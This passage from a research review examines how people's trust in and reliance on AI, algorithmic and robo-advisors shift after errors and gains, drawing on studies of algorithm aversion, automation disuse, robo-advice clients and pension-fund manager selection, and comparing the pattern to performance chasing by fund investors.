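Beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over from one task to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each participant did the three tasks in random order with the same AI assistant. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Once the researchers accounted for people's estimates at the end of the earlier task, the AI's actual accuracy in that task had no detectable effect on where they started the next one.

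The researchers call any carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. A person who knows nothing about an AI's grammar can reasonably infer something about it from how well the AI plans a trip, since a better model is often better at many things. General optimism about AI may also explain part of the link between tasks, since it would raise a person's estimates in all of them. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation began each task with an estimate about 8 points higher.

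Carry-over is more clearly an error when it persists after people have seen evidence against it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after observing otherwise. Dreyfuss and Raux measured how much this can worsen people's choices. Their participants chose between an AI and a human 60 times on two color-coded kinds of math problem, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right on 66% of both kinds, while humans were right on 78% of the first kind and 23% of the second, so the best policy was to choose the AI only for the second kind.

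After all 60 choices, 34% of the people who had worked with a humanlike AI assistant chose it for both kinds of problem. They gave up 12 percentage points of accuracy on the kind that humans did better. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", with no name or conversational style, only 15% chose it for both. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result suggests that people generalize more readily when an AI seems human, perhaps because they expect a person who is good at hard problems to be good at easy ones.

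A good record in one task can therefore lead to something like performance chasing in another. A user may correctly judge the AI's writing but then rely on it for tax advice, which it gives badly. Fund investors would make a similar mistake if they bought a company's bond fund because its stock fund had done well.

### What an average underreaction can hide

Beliefs matter for performance chasing because people act on them. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of handing it the next question by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in people's confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%. But the average participant's estimates moved too little to count as chasing, so averages alone would suggest that users of AI advice underreact to its successes and failures.

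But people decide individually whether to keep using an AI, so the average change in belief can be a poor guide to what they do. Suppose ten users each believe an AI is right 80% of the time, with a prior worth 10 observations, and each would do better alone if it were right less than 70% of the time. After one miss, the Bayesian benchmark lowers each estimate to 73%, so all ten should keep using it. Suppose instead that seven keep their original estimate and three lower theirs by 12 points, to 68%. The average drop is 3.6 points, half of what the benchmark requires, and the average estimate is 76%, but three of the ten now have reason, by their own estimates, to give up a useful advisor after a single error.

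The published data fit this kind of mixture better than a group in which everyone reacts a little, but they do not show how large the strongly reacting minority is. The estimates that changed moved by about the right amount on average, so if some moved too little, others must have moved too far. Coarse use of the slider could produce the same spread.

There is better evidence that the people whose beliefs don't move are partly the same from task to task. In the reanalysis, 17.5% of participants had records best described as flat in all three tasks, and 52.1% had no flat records. If two of a person's records were flat, the third was flat 82% of the time, compared with 11% if neither of the other two was. It is still unknown whether people who react strongly to one AI's failures also react strongly to the next one's.

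## Why people stop using an AI after errors

A lower opinion of an AI matters only if it changes what a person does, and the most drastic change is to stop using the system. Psychologists studied this in operators of industrial plants, aircraft and military equipment long before today's chatbots.

### Operators and faulty machines

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is using it too little. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

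Besides calibration, Lee and See want trust to have good resolution, meaning that a large change in the system's ability produces a large change in trust. They also want people to trust or distrust particular functions separately. An operator who stops using a whole system because one function failed may have good reason to distrust that function but not the others.

An early theory by Muir predicted that trust in a machine would fall quickly after a fault and recover slowly. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) lists a 1996 study by Muir and Moray among those suggesting that people lose trust after errors. People did not always change their behavior when they lost trust. In experiments by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could easily switch each of its three subsystems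 between manual and automatic control, and one subsystem failed from time to time.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that these participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control, even after a failure. Some preferred manual control and others automatic. They may have had little reason to switch, because the faults occurred under both.

Dzindolet and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after deciding. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each right answer on ten randomly chosen photographs. Among students who had just learned that the detector had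 done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

By contrast, students who saw the detector's verdict before deciding were more likely to follow a wrong verdict than to reject a correct one. They misjudged 27% of the photographs the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right. This pattern held whether the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The contrast may be due to the order of events, but it may also be due to the kind of decision, since these students judged photographs one at a time while the other group made a single choice between themselves and a machine.

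Warning systems are a plainer case of people giving up on a machine after errors. Operators who have heard many false alarms start to ignore the alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which publicizing the alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on why people stop using an algorithm after it makes errors. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used real application data to forecast how past students had ranked in their class, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

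The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts about students and learned the results, a second saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

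The model was the better choice in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90% to 97% larger on a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the human and model results, 83% had seen the model do better overall. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies.

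Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The figures from their first study, which count a forecast within five percentiles as a "hit", only partly support this.

| What people saw first | Confidence in model (1 to 5) | Confidence in self (1 to 5) | Guess at model's hit rate | Guess at own hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
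| Neither | 3.0 | 2.7 | 47% | 37% |
| Own results | 3.2 | 2.5 | 48% | 27% |
| Model's results | 2.5 | 2.6 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.7 | 37% | 32% |
| Actual hit rate, from average bonuses | – | – | 18% | 14% |

Confidence in the model fell by about half a point among people who saw its results, while their confidence in themselves hardly changed. The drop was justified, because people who had not seen the results expected far too much of the model. In one of the airline studies, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 perfectly. Estimates of human accuracy also fell after experience.

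People who saw both sets of results still guessed, on average, that the model was right more often than they were, so part of the problem was how they acted on that belief. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results.

Attachment to their own judgment only partly explains why people stop using a model after seeing it err. In the fourth study, people chose between the model and another participant, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it, though more of them bet on the model than in the first study. Choosing their own forecasts over the model's also cost people fairly little. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and people's own forecasts $1.38, out of a possible $10.

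Later studies that Gill and colleagues review had mixed results. In two of them, people's reliance fell more after bad advice from an algorithm than after bad advice from a human. Several others found that people relied more on an algorithm after seeing it make accurate predictions.

### Algorithm appreciation

Other researchers have often cited Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but half the participants believed that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured reliance as

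weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then moves to 152 has gone 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labeled as other people's. The gap was similar for forecasts of how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 and 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 and 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

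Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants staked their bonus on the algorithm 88% of the time when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% of the time when it was their own. None of them had seen the algorithm make a forecast, which largely explains why the two papers' results differ. In the earlier studies, too, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly split. People tend to start with a favorable view of algorithms and think less of them after seeing their errors.

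People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another of their experiments, the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted its answer. They gave it a weight of only 0.34, where 1 means adopting it fully. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when given an algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than ordinary participants did.

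Learning that an AI has the better record can also lead people to prefer it, at least when the alternative is another person rather than themselves. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed a study that reported a general preference for human medical providers. Patients preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. *In Praise of Computation* likewise found that many people moved toward algorithms after learning something about them, although many others did not.

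### More errors from a generative AI

Most of these experiments used simple statistical models or invented advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested how 577 US adults reacted to a generative AI. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures came on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

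Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept the same success rate |
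|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors reduced use, as in the older research, but the average bid was only about a fifth lower after five errors in ten results than after one. This looks like the weak response that Biswas and colleagues found in people's beliefs, but it could also be reasonable. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well, and they may have given some weight to their existing opinion of AI. A person who gave the ten results half the weight, and thought they had a 60% chance of writing good instructions, would also bid 6 cents less after five errors than after one.

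The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because Dreyfuss and Raux, and separately Papenmeier and colleagues, had found that such errors lower people's estimates of accuracy more. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the data are also consistent with errors on easy diagrams lowering bids by about 3 cents more, as much as two additional errors would.

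Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so these errors may affect what people think of AI more than what they pay. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that both error patterns were easy to spot, and that people may not mind a tool's odd weaknesses if they can identify them.

### Reacting to early luck

Participants in the study by Gill and colleagues could start or stop relying on the AI as results came in, unlike those in the diagram experiment. Eighty-eight people played 50 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against a human opponent with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round they made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched.

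Always taking the advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. But players rejected half of the recommendations that contradicted their own choice, and their average score was almost exactly the same as if they had drawn every round.

Players later rejected more of the algorithm's advice if it had made more errors in the first 25 rounds (a correlation of 0.30), and less if it had picked more winners (−0.26). After only five rounds, the number of winners already predicted later reliance, but the number of errors did not clearly predict it. Early success therefore mattered at least as much as early failure, which differs from what Dietvorst and colleagues found.

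Much of that early record was luck. Over 25 rounds, chance moves the share of wins by about 9 percentage points in either direction, roughly twice the algorithm's true advantage. Players who gave up on it after a poor start were mostly reacting to luck, like an investor who sells a fund after a bad quarter. They may have been partly right, since the algorithm does better against predictable opponents and a poor start could have been a sign of an unpredictable one.

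Gill and colleagues also tracked how one round affected the next:

| In the last round, the player | Rejected advice next after a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Rejected the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

Players judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. When they had followed its advice, they were more likely to reject it next time after a draw than after a win. When they had rejected its advice, they were as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win. When they gave up their own first choice to follow the advice and then lost, they became clearly less willing to follow it again only if their first choice would have won.

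### Blaming the wrong system

People who use several AI systems also have to work out which one failed. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisors. One advisor recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and the other how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, so they could not tell from a poor final score which decision had caused it.

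Players scored highest when they launched defensive aircraft late and a few at a time. The defense advisor tended to recommend launching them immediately and together. Its advice was more harmful than the attack advisor's because the timing of attacks mattered less. But after a bad game, many players kept the same defense and delayed their attacks, against the attack advisor's advice.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong advisor, but they inferred the blame from the players' moves. They acknowledge that players may have delayed attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defense. In that case, the players had identified the problem but chosen a poor remedy. The sample is also small.

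An AI may also get little credit for preventing failures. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor made a mistake that an AI caught. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The mistake lowered trust in the advisor, but catching it did not raise trust in the AI. Each person had only one session, so an AI might still earn more trust by catching mistakes repeatedly.

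One system's failure can also make people less willing to use or trust others. Biswas and colleagues describe two studies that found this. In an experiment by Richardson and colleagues, people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks, and when one performed badly, they became less willing to use the other, unrelated ones. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, seeing one AI behave harmfully made people distrust AI systems in general, and this spread further than distrust of one person spread to other people.

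Trusting one AI less because another made an error is reasonable to the extent that the two systems have something in common. Products built on the same model are likely to share some of its faults, so an error by one is evidence about the other. An error by an unrelated system is weak evidence, and a user who acts on it may abandon an advisor that has never given them a wrong answer.

### How quitting stops learning

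A user can stop using an AI that is more accurate than they are without overreacting to its errors. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 70%. The user first estimates the AI's accuracy at 75%, with a prior strength of 4, as if they had already seen three right answers and one wrong one. They update this estimate exactly as the Beta-Bernoulli formula requires and stop using the AI as soon as the estimate drops below 70%.

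If the first answer is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, the estimate falls to 3/5, or 60%, and the user leaves. If the first is right and the second wrong, which happens 16% of the time, the estimate rises to 80% and then falls to 4/6, or 67%, and the user also leaves. So 36% of users abandon the better advisor within two answers. The others get two right answers first. If the third is wrong, their estimate is still 5/7, or 71%, and they stay, but a later run of errors can still drive them away.

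The same rule works better against an AI that is right only 60% of the time, which this user should abandon:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave within two answers | 36% | 64% |
| Within ten answers | 48% | 86% |
| Eventually, if they have enough questions | About 55% | All |

Users who wrongly stay with the worse AI keep seeing its results, so their estimates of its accuracy approach 60% and they eventually leave. But if users wrongly leave the better AI, they stop seeing its results and their estimates stay too low. They then get about ten fewer right answers for every 100 questions they answer alone. Over time, the remaining mistakes are mostly under-reliance.

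In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. People who have bad early experiences with something avoid it, so they don't find out that those experiences were unrepresentative. Good early experiences have no such lasting effect, because people keep using the thing and learn what it is usually like.

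People who stop using an AI too soon would often correct the mistake if they could still see what it would have answered. A user who left after one error, estimating the AI's accuracy at 60%, would be back above the threshold for using it after two right answers in a row, which an AI with 80% accuracy gives 64% of the time. People who overuse an AI correct that mistake only when they learn the results. Participants learned them in some of the experiments by Jones and colleagues but not in others.

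A user who looks ahead should keep using the AI for longer than under the rule in this example, because each further answer also helps show how accurate the AI is. If the user estimates the AI's accuracy at 60%, asking it five more questions yields, on average, 0.5 fewer right answers than working alone. If the AI turns out to be 80% accurate, going back to it yields ten more right answers over the next hundred questions.

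Seeing the results may not be enough to bring people back, however. The Rock-Paper-Scissors players could see in every round whether the advice they had rejected would have won. Even so, the gap between players who rejected a lot of advice and those who rejected little widened as the game went on. The advice gave such a small advantage that 50 rounds may have been too few for players to notice it.

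Fund investors tend to make the opposite mistake, and many stay in the worst funds. Staying in a fund requires no action, while an AI user decides again with every question, so inertia keeps people in a failing fund more than it keeps them using a failing AI. Investors who leave can also still see whether the fund has recovered, as easily as current owners can.

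## What clients of robo-advisors do after gains and losses

Clients of robo-advisors resemble fund investors more closely than most users of AI do, because they can watch their returns month by month and the service keeps managing their money until they stop it. Company records show what these clients did with their own savings. The two most detailed field studies cover Chinese lenders in 2015 and 2016 and US clients of the fund company Vanguard from 2014 to 2018, so they describe an earlier generation of automated advice. In both studies, people cut back or left after bad results, but the average reaction was small.

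### Lenders who counted defaults

On a peer-to-peer lending platform, people lend money to strangers and bear the loss if a borrower defaults. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, obtained the lending histories of 4,374 randomly chosen members of a large Chinese platform. In April 2015 the platform launched a free robo-advisor, which estimated each loan's risk of default and bid on loans that suited the lender's risk tolerance. Lenders could turn it on or off at any time and still choose other loans themselves. By June 2016, 63% had used it for at least one loan.

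Ge and colleagues measured reliance as the share of a lender's bids each month that the robo-advisor made. They tested whether this share depended on the previous month's rate of return and number of defaulted loans, both taken from the lenders' monthly reports. They controlled for lasting differences between lenders and for anything that affected all lenders in the same month.

The robo-advisor's share of bids fell by about 1 percentage point the month after twice as many of its loans defaulted, and rose by about 2 points the month after twice as many hand-picked loans defaulted. These changes are small compared with its average share of around 42%. The paper's text describes a far stronger reaction, but that comes from misinterpreting coefficients on logarithms. Defaults in earlier months and the rate of return had no detectable effect.

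The number of defaults is a poor guide to a loan portfolio's performance. A portfolio of 100 equal loans at 10% interest returns 7.8% if two are a total loss, while one at 20% interest returns 14% if five are. A lender who counts defaults will still prefer the first. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants showed a similar bias, favoring the option that was better most of the time even when it was worse on average.

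The number of defaults also grows with the number of loans. A lender who used the robo-advisor heavily in spring would see more of the loans it picked default in summer, even if it had picked well. If the lender then went back to using it as much as usual, the data would show reliance falling after defaults, although the lender had not reacted to them. So even the 1-point drop may overstate the reaction.

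Lenders' own defaults had a different effect before they had tried the service. Among roughly 950 people who were already lending when it launched, those with twice as many defaults had about 30% lower odds of trying it in the first month. People who choose loans badly have more to gain from help, but Ge and colleagues suggest that defaults made lenders see the whole market as risky. Later defaults, which lenders could not yet have seen, had no detectable effect on adoption, so visible failures seem to have mattered more than lack of skill.

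### Did switching cost the lenders money?

Ge and colleagues conclude that lenders hurt their returns by adjusting their use of the robo-advisor. They compared lenders by how much their monthly share of robo-advised bids varied, controlling for the average share, the kinds of loans and the lenders' age, gender and experience. If the standard deviation of a lender's share was 10 percentage points higher, the monthly return was 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points lower (the paper's text and table give different figures). That is at most about a quarter of a percentage point a year, while the average lender earned about 1% a month.

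Even this small cost may not come from switching, because the study measures switching and returns over the same months. A bad month that prompts a client to switch therefore counts against switching, as in the hindsight effect in fund returns. Suppose two lenders rely entirely on the robo-advisor, and its loans and hand-picked ones both earn 1% a month on average. The first lender earns nothing in an unlucky first month, turns the robo-advisor off for the second month, then turns it back on, earning 1% in every month after the first. The second lender never switches and earns 1% every month. Over a year the first lender averages 0.92% a month, 0.08 points less than the second, although switching cost nothing. That gap is larger than the 0.03 to 0.06 points that Ge and colleagues' estimates would predict for that amount of switching.

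Lenders who switch often may also be worse at choosing loans, and the study did not measure financial knowledge. Ge and colleagues tried to address this by matching lenders from the fifth whose use varied most with similar lenders from the fifth whose use varied least. The frequent switchers still earned less. But only 134 of the 479 lenders had a match, or 59 under a stricter procedure, and matching on age or loan size does not remove the effect of bad luck.

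Another result in the paper makes the conclusion harder to accept. In one of the two samples, lenders who relied on the robo-advisor for everything earned 1.3 points a month less than those who never used it, other things being equal, a gap larger than the average lender's return. The robo-advisor is very unlikely to have been that bad, so the gap probably reflects differences between lenders, which could also explain the apparent cost of switching. If the robo-advisor did perform worse, lenders were sensible to use it less.

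Ge and colleagues do not report how robo-advised and hand-picked loans performed after each change in lenders' use of the robo-advisor. Their study therefore gives some evidence that lenders reacted to recent defaults, but little evidence that reacting cost them money.

### Vanguard clients in falling markets

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*, studied clients of Vanguard's hybrid robo-advisor, who could leave the service altogether. An algorithm managed the portfolio, while a human advisor explained it and helped with matters such as taxes and estate planning. The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service.

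In their model, clients do not know how much more the service will earn than their money would earn elsewhere, so they learn from each month's return. The new estimate moves from the old one toward the latest result:

m_t = m_(t−1) + w_t × (y_t − m_(t−1))

Here m_t is the client's estimate after month t, y_t is that month's return above the alternative, and w_t is the weight on the latest result. The weight depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance. With τ_y for the precision of one month's return and τ_(t−1) for that of the client's existing estimate,

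w_t = τ_y / (τ_(t−1) + τ_y)

Each month adds τ_y to the precision of the estimate, so the weight on each new return shrinks over time. If the client's initial opinion is as precise as n months of returns, the weight on month t's return is 1/(n + t), as in the Beta-Bernoulli model with a prior strength of n.

Suppose a client expects an extra 0.3% a month and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 12 months of returns. If the first month comes in at −4%, that month gets a weight of 1/13 and the client's estimate drops to about −0.03%. If the client still expects 0.3% after three years and then has a −4% month, that month gets a weight of 1/49 and the estimate drops only to 0.21%. Clients in the model leave when the expected benefit of staying is smaller than the continuing discomfort of dealing with an automated service.

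A human advisor can affect a client's initial estimate, how firmly the client holds it, or the client's discomfort. To measure this influence for each client, Greig and colleagues rated the advisor by the share of the advisor's other clients who stayed with the service, so that the client's own departure could not lower the rating. They then split advisors at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups.

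The comparison is fair only if high-retention advisors were not given more loyal clients. Vanguard assigned advisors by who was free for the first call and how many clients they already had, not by how well they kept clients. The two groups of clients had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns, although those with high-retention advisors were about a year younger and slightly more likely to be women. The advisors also had almost no influence on how the algorithm invested, so differences in returns cannot explain why one group stayed longer.

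| Clients who quit in a month | After a rising market | After a falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Low-retention advisor | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| High-retention advisor | 0.28% | 0.30% |

After a rising market, clients of high-retention advisors were about 23% less likely to quit than clients of low-retention advisors. A falling market raised quitting by 37% in the low-retention group but by only about 5% in the high-retention group. Even in the low-retention group after a falling market, where quitting was most common, about 199 of every 200 clients stayed.

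Newer clients reacted more to falling markets. Among clients with low-retention advisors, the monthly rate of quitting after a market fall rose from 0.30% to 0.52% for newer clients and from 0.42% to 0.46% for longer-term clients, though the second increase could be due to chance. Greig and colleagues attribute the difference to learning, since experienced clients have seen many months of returns and one more month changes their estimate very little.

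Estimates in a revised version of the paper, *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), make that explanation less convincing. The observed pattern of quitting implies that clients' initial opinions carried as much weight as about 12 years of returns for those with a low-retention advisor and 20 years for those with a high-retention one. A client whose initial opinion is worth 12 years of returns would give the first month's return a weight of 1/145 and a new month's return three years later a weight of 1/181, only a fifth less. But the extra quitting after a falling market was four-fifths lower among longer-standing clients.

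Clients' rate of quitting may not change in proportion to their beliefs, so learning could still explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that the most easily alarmed clients had already left, so the remaining clients would look calm even if nobody had learned anything.

The revised paper also reports that high-retention advisors met their clients more often in normal times, while low-retention advisors became more active after poor returns. Clients who left low-retention advisors more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's methods, while those who left high-retention advisors more often mentioned cost. Because clients were assigned to advisors almost at random, the results show that the advisor affected whether clients stayed, but not which of the advisors' habits made the difference.

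A loss in a falling market is also weak evidence about the algorithm's quality. Market movements and the share of each portfolio in stocks explained over 75% of the variation in clients' monthly returns, and a similar portfolio held elsewhere would have fallen too. Clients who left after a bad month may have blamed the service for the market's fall, or may have wanted less risk. Greig and colleagues do not report what these clients earned afterwards, so the study cannot show whether leaving cost them money.

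### Judging an algorithm by its luck

Experiments can separate the quality of an algorithm from its luck. For *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) had 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, trade three imaginary stocks for three weeks in the summer of 2020. Participants traded alone for one of the first two weeks and with an algorithm for the other, then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third. Some had an algorithm that followed the best strategy for this market, and others had one that only blocked trades. The best strategy was right only 54.8% of the time because prices moved largely at random. Blocking trades was right 50% of the time, about the same as participants' own decisions.

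Only 36.7% of participants chose to use an algorithm in the third week. Among the quarter who had seen the algorithm do worst, 25% adopted it, compared with 41% of the quarter who had seen it do best. Participants' own luck also mattered. The algorithm was adopted by 46% of those whose own trades were least successful and 31% of those whose trades were most successful. An algorithm made about 30 decisions in its week, so chance alone would typically move its success rate by about 9 percentage points, nearly twice the better algorithm's real advantage over the average participant.

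This is performance chasing. Among people offered the better algorithm, the average participant made about five fewer correct decisions in every 100 by refusing it. People recognized the better algorithm to some extent, but only if they had used it in the week just before the choice. They were then about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt it than the trade-blocking one.

Doing poorly on their own made these participants more likely to choose the algorithm, whereas defaults had made the Chinese lenders less likely to try one. The participants had already used the algorithm when they chose, so they could compare its results with their own. Lenders already using the robo-advisor likewise used it more after defaults on loans they had picked themselves.

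In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) tested how much people need to know about their own ability. In December 2020 they asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast real share prices 30 days ahead, then showed them an algorithm's forecast and let them revise. Participants learned at the start that the algorithm's average error was either 4.9% or 18.4%. Some also made ten practice forecasts, with an average error of about 8%, and saw the results. The table shows the average weight participants gave the algorithm's forecast, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

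| What participants knew | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's average error | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| That and their own practice results | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Both, and the algorithm's practice results | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, people relied on the two algorithms about equally, although one had almost four times the error of the other. An error of 18.4% is hard to judge for someone who does not know whether their own would be 8% or 30%. Practice helped people reject the bad algorithm, but they still gave it enough weight to make their forecasts worse.

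In a second task, participants chose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. Those who had seen only their own practice results chose the bad algorithm 20% of the time. Those who had also seen its practice forecasts chose it 28% of the time, even though they knew its long-run error. This was probably because its average error on the ten practice stocks happened to be only 10.1%.

### Chatbots and AI portfolios

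More recent evidence covers investors who use chatbots, but little of it concerns how they react to losses. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance, according to OpenAI figures cited in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026). People may follow such advice without any track record to judge it by. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted either the plainly better or the worse of two virtual index funds. Promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and promoting the worse one lowered that share by almost 30.

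In three experiments with 1,176 people, Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more than a professional's, but the difference was smaller when they saw how the investments were performing along the way. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Learning that the investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust in the advisor far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof of how it worked. However, this experiment measured reactions to imagined losses rather than real ones.

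Investors can now also copy portfolios that use AI. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) describes one that uses Anthropic's Claude for research, while a human team sets the strategy and controls the investments. Between its launch in March 2026 and 4 August, it gained 19.0%, compared with 12.2% for the S&P 500, and attracted about $27 million. A month later, its gain since launch was 31.1% and its assets were $49.4 million.

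If the portfolio held $27 million on 4 August, its gains over the next month would have raised that to about $29.7 million. The other $19.7 million would be new money, a flow of 73% in one month by Sirri and Tufano's formula. That looks like performance chasing, but a new product with a famous name might have grown quickly anyway, and the portfolio has not yet had a bad year.

Records of this length are a poor basis for choosing an AI investor. ThinkAdvisor's *Why AI Bots Aren't Ready to Replace Your Fund Manager* (2026) reports an expert's view that most public trading contests between AI models are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Even a long lead can disappear. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that hedge funds driven by AI outperformed others in the early years, but that their advantage shrank. It was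 about half a percentage point a month before 2017 and indistinguishable from zero afterwards, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*.

How quickly investors leave after losses may depend on what happens if they do nothing. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) ran a ten-week investment experiment. By the last week, 38% of people investing without help held only cash, compared with 25% of those who received a robo-advisor's recommendations and 0.4% of those whose robo-advisor carried out its recommendations unless they overruled it. People in the last group could have moved to cash at any time, so inertia probably explains much of the difference. If copied portfolios also keep trading until an investor steps in, their owners may be as slow to leave after losses as the Vanguard clients were.

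## How organizations choose and drop advisors

Pension fund staff invest other people's money and have to explain their choices to a board, unlike a client who leaves a robo-advisor. A manager who buys an AI system for a company is in much the same position as the pension fund staff. Organizations can also use consultants, questionnaires and years of records to choose more carefully than an individual can, but pension funds use all of these and still chase past returns.

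### Hiring winners and firing losers

Pension funds, endowments and foundations, which researchers call plan sponsors, mostly hire outside firms to invest their money. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Goyal and Wahal followed 3,400 sponsors from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, and on average those managers then stopped beating it. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have earned about the same by keeping the old one.

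A 2006 draft of the paper covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings. LeCompte, in *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers*, gives its main figures, which are total returns above the market over three years:

| Managers | Three years before the decision | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Hired to invest in domestic stocks | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Hired to invest in international stocks | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Fired for poor returns | Not clearly different from zero | 4.3% |

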